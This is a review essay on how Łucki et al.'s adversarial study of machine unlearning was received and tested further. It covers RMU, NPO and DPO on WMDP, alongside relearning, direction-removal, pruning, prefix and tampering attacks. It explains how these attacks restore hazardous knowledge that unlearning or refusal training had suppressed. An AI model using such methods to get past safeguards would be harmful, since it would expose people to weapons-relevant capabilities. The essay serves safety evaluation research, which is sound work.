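# How Łucki et al.'s adversarial test of machine unlearning was received, and what later work made of it

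## What was unlearning meant to do, and who first doubted it?

Machine unlearning is meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The idea began with privacy. European law lets people ask a company to delete their data, and a model that learned from those data may still carry traces of them. AI safety researchers later took up the idea because they wanted to remove knowledge that a language model could use to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (September 2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues reported that the leading methods mostly hid hazardous knowledge rather than removing it. Two groups had published similar doubts that summer, and the inventors of the best-known method had already reported one of its main weaknesses.

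The older safeguard is refusal training. A language model learns from trillions of words of internet text, far too much for anyone to sift out everything dangerous. Developers therefore add a shorter round of further training (fine-tuning) that teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds to a question about, say, pathogens, but it doesn't remove the answer, so an attacker only has to keep the refusal from triggering. Researchers keep finding prompts that do this, known as "jailbreaks". Łucki and colleagues also point to earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data undid a model's safety training. Removing the knowledge looked sturdier because a jailbreak can't extract an answer that the model doesn't have.

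Strictly, unlearning succeeds if the model is indistinguishable from one that never saw the texts it was meant to forget. Training a second large model to make that comparison costs too much, so in practice researchers use two collections of text. The forget set holds content they want to remove, such as papers on enhanced pandemic pathogens, and the retain set holds content they want to keep, such as general biology. They then check that the model's test scores drop sharply on the first subject and hold steady on the second.

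How demanding such a check is depends on the tester's access to the model. A tester with black-box access can only query the model, while one with white-box access can also read and change its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text). Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, has white-box access to it.

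### WMDP and RMU

The standard test and the standard method for unlearning hazardous knowledge both come from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024). The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), is multiple-choice. The current version has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The first release had 4,157, according to the Center for AI Safety's launch post, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

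The published questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge. To avoid releasing sensitive information, Li and colleagues removed questions that experts had flagged, and two more experts checked every question in biology and chemistry. To test the proxy, the team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions private. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions track knowledge of more dangerous facts of the same kind, but weaker evidence about whether a person could act on them. The team acknowledges the common objection that laboratory equipment and materials are the real bottleneck, and answers that this bottleneck may ease and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it.

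The method that accompanied the benchmark is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, passes a text through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds something to it. RMU interferes with that vector at one fairly early layer. Before training starts, the developer draws a random direction *u* of length one and keeps it fixed. Fine-tuning then minimises a loss with two parts:

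$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \, \lVert h_{\text{new}}(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 \; + \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \, \lVert h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{old}}(x) \rVert^2$$

Here *h*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) stands for the activations of the model being trained at the chosen layer, and *h*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) for those of a frozen copy of the original. The first part is small when hazardous text produces activations close to a large constant *c* times the random direction. The second is small when ordinary text produces the same activations as before, and α sets the weight of this second part. Training adjusts only the chosen layer and the two before it. Later layers stay the same, but on hazardous text they now receive large, meaningless activations that they cannot turn into an answer.

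An earlier form of the method, CUT, pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's lack of knowledge. Li and colleagues then found that the direction did not matter and that the gain came from making the activations large, so they switched to a random direction. In hindsight, the method was probably not locating particular facts and deleting them, since it worked equally well with any random direction.

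RMU was very effective at lowering test scores. The table shows the accuracy Li and colleagues report, in per cent, before and after unlearning. MMLU is an exam across 57 subjects, used to check general ability.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

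Rival methods did much worse than RMU. LLMU, for example, left Zephyr's biology score at 59.5% and still lowered its MMLU score by 13 points. But RMU was imprecise and also removed harmless introductory virology. Zephyr's score on the virology part of MMLU fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would produce. WMDP and RMU are both still in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) proposes a new unlearning technique and compares it with RMU on WMDP.

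A low score might only mean that the knowledge is still in the model but no longer appears in its answers, so Li and colleagues ran two further tests. They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the model's activations at every layer. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the team concluded that the method, then still called CUT, "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". They then used GCG, an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply when added to a prompt. Against the original Yi-34B, the search succeeded in under 50 steps. Against the unlearned model, it still produced gibberish after 2,500. This second test covered only two questions, one from biology and one from cybersecurity, and the team called it qualitative.

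They also tested the method against fine-tuning, and it failed. After applying RMU to Mistral-7B, they trained the model further on the cybersecurity forget set, and its WMDP score recovered. They acknowledged in a caption that "RMU does not mitigate risks from open-source models". But this result doesn't show whether RMU had removed the knowledge, because the forget set contains the material that RMU is supposed to remove. The model could have lost that material completely and learned it again.

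Two other training methods recur in this debate. DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one over the rejected one, without reinforcement learning. If the preferred answer to every hazardous question is a refusal, this is ordinary safety training, and Łucki and colleagues used it as such for comparison. NPO, from *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), is an unlearning method that uses only rejected answers, training the model away from them without specifying what should replace them. A cruder related method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set and wrecks the model if continued too long. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) explains that NPO avoids this by adjusting how strongly it trains the model away from the rejected answers as training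 proceeds.

### The doubts of summer 2024

An experimenter can tell whether a model is remembering removed content or learning it again only if the new training text does not contain the answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) first posted such experiments in June 2024, in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* They briefly fine-tuned unlearned models on loosely related public text and tested whether the removed content came back. This is a relearning attack, and they called their version benign because the text itself is harmless.

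On WMDP they asked the questions without the answer options and had another language model grade the replies from 1 to 10. One model averaged 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after further training on public articles, which was close to its level before unlearning. NPO did no better. In a variant that adjusts only a small number of weights, the original Zephyr scored 5.92, the NPO version scored 1, and the relearned version scored 5.08. These grades deserve some caution, since a model reduced to near-gibberish will gain points just by becoming fluent again, and a language model is not an ideal judge of technical accuracy.

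Their other experiments avoid that problem because the right output is a known string of text. In one, a model had memorised a passage from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearned it. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it on general facts about the characters, with no text from the passage, and its completions of the passage became far closer to the original than the unlearned model's had been. In another, they had a model memorise lists of first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", and unlearned the lists until the pair never appeared. Then they fine-tuned it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony" and never contained "Mark". Enough of this training brought "Mark" back in every trial when the pair had occurred seven times in the original data, but never when it had occurred only once. So the unlearning had made both names less likely without removing the link between them.

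RMU, the method with the strongest claim to have removed hazardous knowledge, held up better than the rest. Hu and colleagues could restore its multiple-choice answers, more easily if they knew which layer the method had scrambled, but they could not get the model to complete sentences from the removed material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) agrees that the content comes back, but finds that a shared topic matters less than Hu and colleagues supposed and shared sentence structure matters more.

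A month later, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) compared the activations of the original Zephyr with those of the published RMU version on hazardous prompts. They reported the results in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note posted on the forum LessWrong on 23 July. The two models' activations look alike up to the layer that RMU targets, where the RMU model's activations suddenly become much larger. Arditi and Chughtai's explanation is that the RMU model adds a lot of "junk" to the residual stream whenever the text is hazardous, and that this junk makes the later layers produce nonsense.

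If that is right, removing the junk should repair the model. Arditi and Chughtai estimated the direction of the junk from the average difference between the two models' activations, then stopped the RMU model from writing anything along that direction. This is a cleaner test than fine-tuning because the model gets no new training, so any knowledge that returns must already have been in the weights.

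The repaired model wrote coherently again, and on WMDP it recovered about 71% of the accuracy lost in unlearning for biology and 45% for cybersecurity. Łucki and colleagues later reran this intervention and got a similar result for biology: accuracy reached 54.2%, against 64.4% for the original model and 29.9% for the unlearned one, so roughly 70% of the loss was recovered. Some answers stayed wrong, however. On one biology question, the original Zephyr gave a specific fact, while the repaired model replied in fluent English that no such fact was known.

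Arditi and Chughtai therefore split RMU's effect in two. The shallow mechanism is the junk, which anyone with white-box access can remove. The deeper mechanism is whatever keeps knowledge inaccessible after that. They guessed that RMU repurposes neurons, so that those that used to respond to hazardous text still do, but now write junk instead of contributing to the answer. A preliminary check of this guess was inconclusive. The "deep" part is defined only by what one simple intervention failed to restore, so some of that knowledge may really be gone, and some may be recoverable with a better tool. The note's title also fits biology better than cybersecurity, where more than half of the loss remained, although the loss there was small to begin with, which makes the percentage less reliable.

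One of the WMDP authors replied in the comments under the post and took the criticism well. This author wrote that the team had mostly considered attackers who use a model through a company's API, without access to its weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune models this way. In the reply's scenario, the attacker fine-tunes the model first, the company then applies unlearning, and the attacker can query the result only after that. The team had therefore concentrated on probes and GCG. The same author wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust kind of refusal. A later comment from the WMDP side correctly added that the paper had reported the weakness to fine-tuning from the start.

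The reply is fair as a statement about risk. A customer who never has access to the weights after unlearning can't remove a direction from the activations or run a relearning attack, and has to rely on prompts. But the reply doesn't justify the conclusion the team had drawn from its probes. A method merely masks information if the information remains in the weights, whoever has access to them, and a repair that restores 71% of the lost biology score without any training is strong evidence of masking. Li and colleagues had also listed cleaning up models before release among the uses of unlearning, which goes beyond the API case. The defence also requires the company to unlearn again after every customer's fine-tuning. If it unlearns its model once and then sells fine-tuning on top, the customer has the access that Hu and colleagues used for their attack.

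## What did Łucki and colleagues find, and how was it received?

In summer 2024, Hu and colleagues cast doubt on unlearning by training unlearned models further, and Arditi and Chughtai did so by editing a model's activations. Łucki and colleagues used both approaches and three others on the same models, and compared unlearning with ordinary refusal training. Four of their five tests recovered most of the biology accuracy that RMU had removed.

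Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning to have failed if any method recovers significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that carry little or no information about the removed knowledge. Neither approach reteaches the model that knowledge. They set no threshold for "significant", which hardly matters for RMU but does matter for NPO, where the attacks recovered much less accuracy.

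This is stricter than checking whether a model's outputs look like those of a model never trained on the data. Łucki and colleagues argue that a language model can pass that check and still hold the knowledge in its weights. They left out ECO, a method that beats RMU on WMDP, because it leaves the model unchanged. ECO uses a separate detector to spot hazardous questions and scrambles them before they reach the model, so the team regards it as a safety filter.

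### The five tests

All the main tests used Zephyr-7B, the smallest of the three models in Li and colleagues' results. The team used the published RMU version and trained the NPO and DPO versions themselves. Those two methods need questions with answers, but WMDP supplies only documents for training, so the team had an OpenAI model write about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from each of WMDP's forget and retain sets. Both methods trained the model against the correct answers to the hazardous questions. The team added training on harmless questions to NPO, because NPO alone wrecked the model.

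The team had white-box access to every model and the original Zephyr for comparison. They scored each model by taking the most probable of the four answer letters as its answer, even if the model would have written a refusal or gibberish.

A little fine-tuning is enough to bring the answers back. The team used between 5 and 1,000 examples from the forget set, the retain set or WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that contain little about hazardous topics.

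Arditi and Chughtai estimated a single activation direction for the whole model and removed it. Łucki and colleagues extended this method by estimating a separate direction for each layer.

The team pruned the models by deleting weights that mattered for hazardous text but not for general ability. If a model answers hazardous questions better after losing some of its weights, those weights were suppressing the answers. The deleted weights made up only 0.9% of the total for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO.

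Łucki and colleagues used optimised prefixes to test whether text alone could undo the protection. GCG, the automated search for such text, had failed against RMU in Li and colleagues' test, and Łucki's team worked out why. Once a hazardous word has set off RMU's noise, the noise stays in the residual stream for every later word. Standard GCG tries to make the model begin a compliant answer, but the noise has already started by then. Even when the team supplied the start of a correct answer, the model continued with nonsense. They therefore searched for text to place before the question that would stop the noise from starting. They optimised it on only six questions, and it raised accuracy across the whole biology test.

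Another experiment supports this explanation. Inserting stray characters throughout a question barely changed the RMU model's score, but altering only the words that set off the noise brought the score within 2.2 percentage points of the original Zephyr's on the same altered questions. The trigger is also crude enough to affect harmless questions. When the team asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the RMU model began with sensible advice about washing hands and then produced nonsense.

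The last test, Logit Lens, reads the model without changing it. It converts the residual stream at each layer into a prediction of the next word, as if that layer were the final one. This can reveal a correct answer that forms midway through the model but that later layers hide. In the original Zephyr, correct answers become readable at layer 19 of 32.

### How much came back

The recovered share is the part of the lost accuracy that an attack restores:

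$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{after attack} - \text{unlearned}}{\text{original} - \text{unlearned}}$$

The original Zephyr scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions, and the RMU version scored 29.9%. Fine-tuning raised the RMU version's score to 62.4%, which recovered (62.4 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9), or about 94%, of the lost accuracy. The table gives the accuracy after each attack, in per cent, with the recovered share in brackets.

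| Test on WMDP biology | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning (5 forget-set examples) | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |
| Removing directions | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
| Pruning | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |
| Optimised prefix | 53.9 (70%) | 46.0 (47%) | 49.0 (58%) |
| Logit Lens (best layer) | 31.8 (6%) | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) |

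The excess over 100% is noise, since 0.3 points is about four questions out of 1,273. Removing directions restored all the accuracy RMU had taken away, without any training. Arditi and Chughtai had recovered much less by removing a single direction, so a better version of their method could undo much of what they called the deeper part of RMU's effect.

The fine-tuning row should be read with more caution because those five examples come from the forget set. Five texts can hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions, but using them breaks the team's own rule about unrelated data. The runs that used the retain set come closer to meeting that rule. Ten examples brought RMU to 61.6%, DPO to 57.0% and NPO to 52.7%, while general ability, measured by MMLU, fell by less than two points. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

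On cybersecurity, where there was less to lose, fine-tuning likewise recovered about 94% of what RMU had removed.

### The comparison with safety training

Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods "are not different from safety training". But RMU, the best-known unlearning method, did worse than DPO in all four tests that interfered with the model or its input. On this evidence, the unlearning was easier to undo than a refusal trained with DPO, so they understate RMU's weakness.

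RMU did better than DPO only on Logit Lens, where it stayed close to guessing at every layer. This agrees with Li and colleagues' probe results, but not with the other four tests. The most likely explanation is that RMU's noise hides the answer from anyone who only reads the activations, and that removing the noise makes the answer readable again. Resistance to probing is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed, at least for a method that works by adding noise.

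The results for NPO are more favorable to unlearning. In all five biology tests, the team recovered less knowledge from NPO than from DPO, the refusal training used for comparison. The team sees "signs of deep unlearning" in NPO. But NPO also reduced the model's general ability. Its MMLU score was 52.1%, against 58.1% for the original model and 57.1% for RMU, though this was still above DPO's 49.7%.

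The table does show that advantage, but it looks fragile. NPO recovered further with ten retain-set examples than with five from the forget set, and 1,000 retain-set examples completely undid NPO's unlearning. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning recovered about 74% of the loss for NPO and 71% for DPO, so NPO has no lead there. NPO seems to slow recovery in biology, but the fine-tuning results give little reason to think it removed the knowledge.

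The DPO model is also an unusual stand-in for safety training. The team trained it on narrow multiple-choice questions, much like those in the test, and accepted a loss of more than eight points on MMLU, which a company selling a chatbot probably would not. Its protection depended heavily on the format of the training data. An early version trained only on text laid out as a chat scored 28.7% on hazardous biology in that layout and 46.8% outside it. The team then mixed both layouts in training. The experiment has only one final version of each method in each subject, and a different refusal-trained model might have done better or worse.

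So I would not read much into the exact ranking of the three methods. There is better evidence that they share the same kind of weakness. All three models gave hazardous answers again after training on text that didn't teach those answers, and also when given a prefix, which left their weights unchanged.

### What the recovered answers are worth

The abstract calls the ten retain-set examples "unrelated". They don't overlap with the forget set, but the biology examples come from general biology papers, so they are related in subject. A sceptic could say that they help the model reconstruct some of what it lost. The NPO and DPO results are also harder to interpret because the team fine-tuned those models on multiple-choice questions with correct answers. Such training can raise the score without teaching any hazardous fact, by getting the model used to answering multiple-choice questions again.

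WikiText is a better control for subject matter. Łucki and colleagues plot the results of fine-tuning on WikiText but don't give the numbers, and their claim about ten examples refers to the retain set. For NPO and DPO, they turned the Wikipedia text into multiple-choice questions too, so the format is still a complication.

The tests without training are a more direct answer to the sceptic. In one variant, the team estimated the directions to remove by comparing the unlearned model's activations on hazardous questions with its activations on Wikipedia text, without using the original Zephyr. This raised the RMU model's accuracy to 52.5%, recovering about 66% of what unlearning had removed, so the conclusion about RMU doesn't depend on how unrelated the retain set is. The same variant raised the NPO model's accuracy to 49.4%, recovering about 57% of the loss, though its MMLU score fell by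 several points. The claim that NPO left *all* the knowledge in place still depends on the fine-tuning runs.

A model can also recover its test score without giving useful answers. A multiple-choice test measures whether a model still ranks the right option above three wrong ones, but someone trying to build a weapon needs it to explain things correctly and in order. The team could easily craft prefixes that made the RMU model conversational again, but its answers were then "often incorrect and overconfident". Among the 24 prefixes they compared, those with the highest test scores did not necessarily produce the most fluent text, and some recovered most of the knowledge while the model's writing remained illegible.

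This matters less for the other attacks. The RMU model scored about as well on MMLU after fine-tuning or the removal of directions as it had before, and Arditi and Chughtai's simpler repair had already produced coherent text. But Łucki and colleagues don't report expert grading of written answers to hazardous questions after any of the attacks. They give strong evidence on whether the knowledge is still in the weights, but much weaker evidence on how much it would help an attacker in practice.

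The prefix results also cast doubt on some common measures of attack success. Many researchers treat a jailbreak as successful if the reply contains no refusal phrases, or if another language model judges it compliant. Łucki and colleagues point out that a fluent, cooperative reply can be wrong, so these measures may overstate success. Multiple-choice scores can also mislead, since they can rise while the replies stay useless.

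### Workshops, journal and later use

The paper did well at workshops. The programme for *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024), a workshop at the major machine-learning conference NeurIPS, lists it as one of six spotlights among dozens of posters. Co-author Javier Rando lists it on his homepage, *AI Safety and Security*, as the workshop's "Best Technical Paper", although the programme names no award winners. Łucki and colleagues also presented it as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

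*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, published the paper in 2025. In the journal abstract, Łucki and colleagues repeated the claims from the workshop abstract almost word for word. They did not soften their main conclusion after peer review.

Barez, Fu and colleagues cite Łucki et al. in their January 2025 survey, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, as one of several works showing that the right input can extract unlearned knowledge. They argue that simple measures of unlearning are unsuitable where safety depends on it, and that researchers need to test it adversarially. The citation of Łucki et al. is slightly odd, because the paper's prefixes recovered less from RMU than fine-tuning or removing directions did, and often left the replies unusable. The survey cites other work, including that of Hu and colleagues, to show how easily fine-tuning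 recovers unlearned knowledge.

Barez and colleagues also argue that a model might rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge it was supposed to keep, a problem that better removal would not solve. A model that has forgotten a particular chemical synthesis but still knows chemistry may be able to work the synthesis out again or find another route. They do not demonstrate this, but it limits what passing all five of Łucki and colleagues' tests would prove, because a model could have lost the facts and still be able to derive them. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, since the task there is to remove specific records.

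Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) also applied three of the tests to toxic language, in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. Their method, REPO, trains a small classifier to tell toxic from harmless text by the model's activations, while training the model to make the two indistinguishable. They then attacked the resulting model with fine-tuning, the removal of directions and optimised prefixes. Their fine-tuning followed Łucki et al.'s general recipe, using either a few examples from the forget set or many from the retain set.

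Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues report that REPO stopped fine-tuning and prefix attacks that defeated earlier methods. They measured the toxicity of the text the models wrote, so they did not have to infer from multiple-choice scores whether a model could give a usable answer. The result is encouraging, but their models were GPT-2 and the two-billion-parameter Gemma, which are very small by 2026 standards. Toxicity is also a different target from hazardous knowledge, since a model can stop being abusive without forgetting any facts.

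Turning these attacks into a standard checklist carries some risk. Łucki and colleagues got their prefixes to work only after studying why the usual search failed against RMU. Passing the same tests is a sensible minimum for a new defence, but an attacker who has studied REPO would look for weaknesses specific to REPO.

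## Have other tests confirmed the finding?

Other groups have confirmed the main finding for knowledge that a model picks up in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns from internet text. The evidence is mixed for facts that a model learns later, and some of the tests have problems.

The cleanest confirmation came within weeks of Łucki et al., in October 2024. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposed a test that largely avoids the usual objection to relearning attacks.

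### Retraining on independent facts

A relearning attack may simply reteach the answers. Experimenters usually guard against this by training on very little data, but nobody knows what amount is small enough. Deeb and Roger instead picked facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the year Pac-Man came out and the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. They made the model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model gets those right, it can't have learned the answers from the retraining, so they must still have been in its weights. Using unrelated facts also lets the attacker train on hundreds of them instead of five or ten.

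Their definition of removal is strict. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has really removed that date, the final weights should look no different from those in a world where the answer was 1949, apart from the randomness of training. Formally,

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where θ stands for the weights before unlearning, *U* for the unlearning procedure, *Y* for the answer, and *I* for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Nobody can compute this directly for a large language model, so accuracy on the held-out facts stands in for it.

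Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set), and training on wrong answers. They tested the methods on three sets of knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Removing the overlap left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions.

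For every method and all three collections, they report a recovery rate of at least 88%, as long as unlearning had cost the model little of its other knowledge. They define the rate as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

The recovery rate is the model's accuracy after the attack as a share of its original accuracy, while the recovered share counts only the accuracy that unlearning took away. The two measures differ widely because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy. Suppose the original model scores 65% and the unlearned one 30%. An attack that achieved nothing would still have a recovery rate of 46%, and a rate of 88% would correspond to a recovered share of about 78%. So the 88% can't be compared directly with the 94% that Łucki and colleagues recovered from RMU by fine-tuning.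 The rate also overstates the success of the attack on wrong-answer training, which had lowered accuracy less.

Even so, retraining clearly recovered most of the knowledge. Harsher unlearning did little to prevent this. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, retraining still restored high accuracy on the historical years. They also retrained the published RMU version of Zephyr, the same model that Łucki's team attacked, and recovered most of what it had lost.

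They checked the test itself by hiding facts in a model. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on them fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore find hidden knowledge, at least in this case. It could still miss facts hidden separately in different places, so a low score after retraining is weaker evidence that facts were removed than a high score is that they were hidden.

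### The birthday correction

Deeb and Roger had to correct their result for a fourth collection, which consisted of names and birth years they had invented. They fine-tuned the model on these facts, then ran the unlearning methods and the test as before. At first, retraining brought these facts back too. Then a reviewer for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, asked about duplicate names, and some names did appear more than once with different birth years. Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates and reran the experiments.

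The recovery rate for gradient difference and wrong-answer training fell below 35%. Guessing would score at least 25% on this measure, so unlearning seemed to have removed most of the birthdays. RMU's recovery rate stayed high, and the results for the three collections of pretraining knowledge stayed the same. Deeb and Roger added a note on the error to the paper.

They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which later training can easily reverse. Pretraining knowledge may sit deeper because the model was trained on it in many forms over a much longer period. Or invented birthdays might be easier to remove cleanly because they connect to nothing else the model has learned. But the exact years of historical events are fairly isolated facts too, and those came back. It's hard to say how general the difference is from only one set of facts learned during fine-tuning.

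The correction matters most for benchmarks built on invented facts. In TOFU, a popular one, experimenters fine-tune a model on the biographies of 200 fictitious authors and then make it forget some of them. A method could do well on TOFU and still fail to remove knowledge from pretraining. Hazardous knowledge mostly comes from pretraining, and WMDP tests for it without first fine-tuning the model on it, so the correction doesn't weaken the case against RMU.

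### Tampering attacks as a forecast

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested a much wider range of attacks and defences. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved each model at eight points during training, and added one published model, for 65 models in all. They ran five attacks that change only the input and six model tampering attacks, which alter the weights or activations, on these models.

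The table gives WMDP biology accuracy, in per cent, for the best version of each of four methods. ELM (erasure of language memory) and representation rerouting are later alternatives to RMU, and TAR is meant to withstand tampering. MT-Bench measures how well a model writes longer answers.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
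| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

For RMU, the best input attack recovered about 18% of the lost accuracy and the best tampering attack about 70%. Fine-tuning was the most effective attack. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, yet they raised the score by more than 30 percentage points for every method that had left the model usable. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised it by more than 25 points. TAR mostly resisted the attacks, but its models could barely write a fluent answer.

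Some of these fine-tuning runs used biology papers from the forget set, which Deeb and Roger's design rules out. Che and colleagues' results therefore show how easily an attacker can recover a capability, which is what matters to anyone publishing weights. The results are less informative about whether unlearning had ever removed the knowledge, though so few papers can hardly have retaught most of what the test covers.

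Che and colleagues' second finding concerns models that outsiders can only query. A search for harmful prompts gives only a lower limit on what a model can do, because the next prompt might work better. They asked whether testers could use tampering to gauge a model's vulnerability to prompt attacks they hadn't thought of. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five input attacks. They then tested a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team couldn't access. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Milder tampering, such as pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, was also useful because its success tended to rise and fall with that of the prompt attacks.

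This is a good argument for tampering tests even when a company keeps its weights private. But the results are less solid than they would be with 65 independent models, because all 65 derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and most are snapshots from the same few training runs.

### What prompts alone can recover

RMU has held up well in several tests that used only prompts. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, rephrased WMDP questions, translated them, and put worked examples from other subjects before them. The largest reported increase in accuracy, 1,750%, was a rise from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still worse than guessing. Scores could start that low because refusals and gibberish counted as wrong answers. On hazardous biology, the most effective prompts raised RMU's accuracy from 14.6% to 29.3% on Zephyr and from 10.8% to 21.3% on Llama, mostly because the models answered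 more often.

Doshi and Stickland then fine-tuned the same models on ordinary web text. The scores of the RMU versions of Zephyr and Llama rose to about 66% and 72%, roughly their levels before unlearning. So the two kinds of test gave opposite impressions of whether the models still had the knowledge.

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried a similar range of prompts on eight methods. RMU's accuracy stayed near 30%, and linear probes found almost nothing in its activations. ELM did much worse, as adding irrelevant text in another language before the question raised its accuracy to 57.3%. Jang and colleagues conclude that RMU achieves "robust knowledge removal".

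Jang and colleagues show that the RMU model resists their prompts, but this doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from its weights. Łucki and colleagues had already restored the model's full score by editing its activations.

Łucki and colleagues reasonably cite Doshi and Stickland's prompt results as a reason not to rely on black-box tests. Their explanation of why the usual prompt search fails against RMU also fits the results of Che and colleagues, whose off-the-shelf attacks got RMU only to 34%. The prefix Łucki's team designed for RMU did much better, though on a different model. Deeb and Roger also point to work in which people jailbroke RMU by hand, even though it had resisted many automated attacks. How well RMU resists prompts therefore depends a good deal on who writes them.

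The newest study of this kind reports a much worse result for RMU. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues had a second language model write and revise prompts to attack four unlearning methods, including RMU and NPO. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against NPO and 84.3% against RMU, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. On the standard test, the model treated with NPO had looked almost like a model never trained on the forgotten material. Microsoft Research described the work for a wider audience in a blog post of 30 November, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

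These numbers don't transfer to hazardous knowledge. The facts come from TOFU, so the model, a Llama with three billion parameters, learned them by fine-tuning, and the attacks covered 40 questions about two invented authors. If Deeb and Roger are right, facts learned this late should be easier to remove, which would make the failure more striking. But the scoring is loose. Another model judged how much of each answer had leaked, anything above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as a success, and a human checker agreed with the verdict in seven of ten cases. In Gupta and colleagues' featured example, the model correctly says that an author surnamed Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which it might have guessed. The success rate should be compared with the rate on a model that had never seen these authors, but Gupta and colleagues compare it only with the rate on the model before unlearning.

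### Can a test teach the answers?

If a model had really lost the knowledge, every test described so far could give a wrong result in only one way, by putting the knowledge back. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens more than people assume. Three of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, and two of those three, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal, also co-wrote Che and colleagues' paper. Feng's team name Łucki et al. and examine two of their five tests, fine-tuning and the optimised prefix.

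To test fine-tuning, they trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy rose on questions about the others. Phi-1.5 had no information about those other authors, so the training questions must have contained patterns that helped it guess. Higher accuracy after training on the retain set therefore doesn't always mean that a model still holds the knowledge it was meant to unlearn.

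This is a problem for tests that use TOFU, but Feng and colleagues don't show that the same leak occurs in WMDP. They also mistakenly say that the five examples that nearly restored RMU's score came from the retain set. Łucki and colleagues took those five from the forget set, although ten from the retain set did almost as well. Deeb and Roger had run much the same check on their own data. A model that had never seen the invented birthdays reached only 31.2% after retraining on some of them, compared with 25% for guessing.

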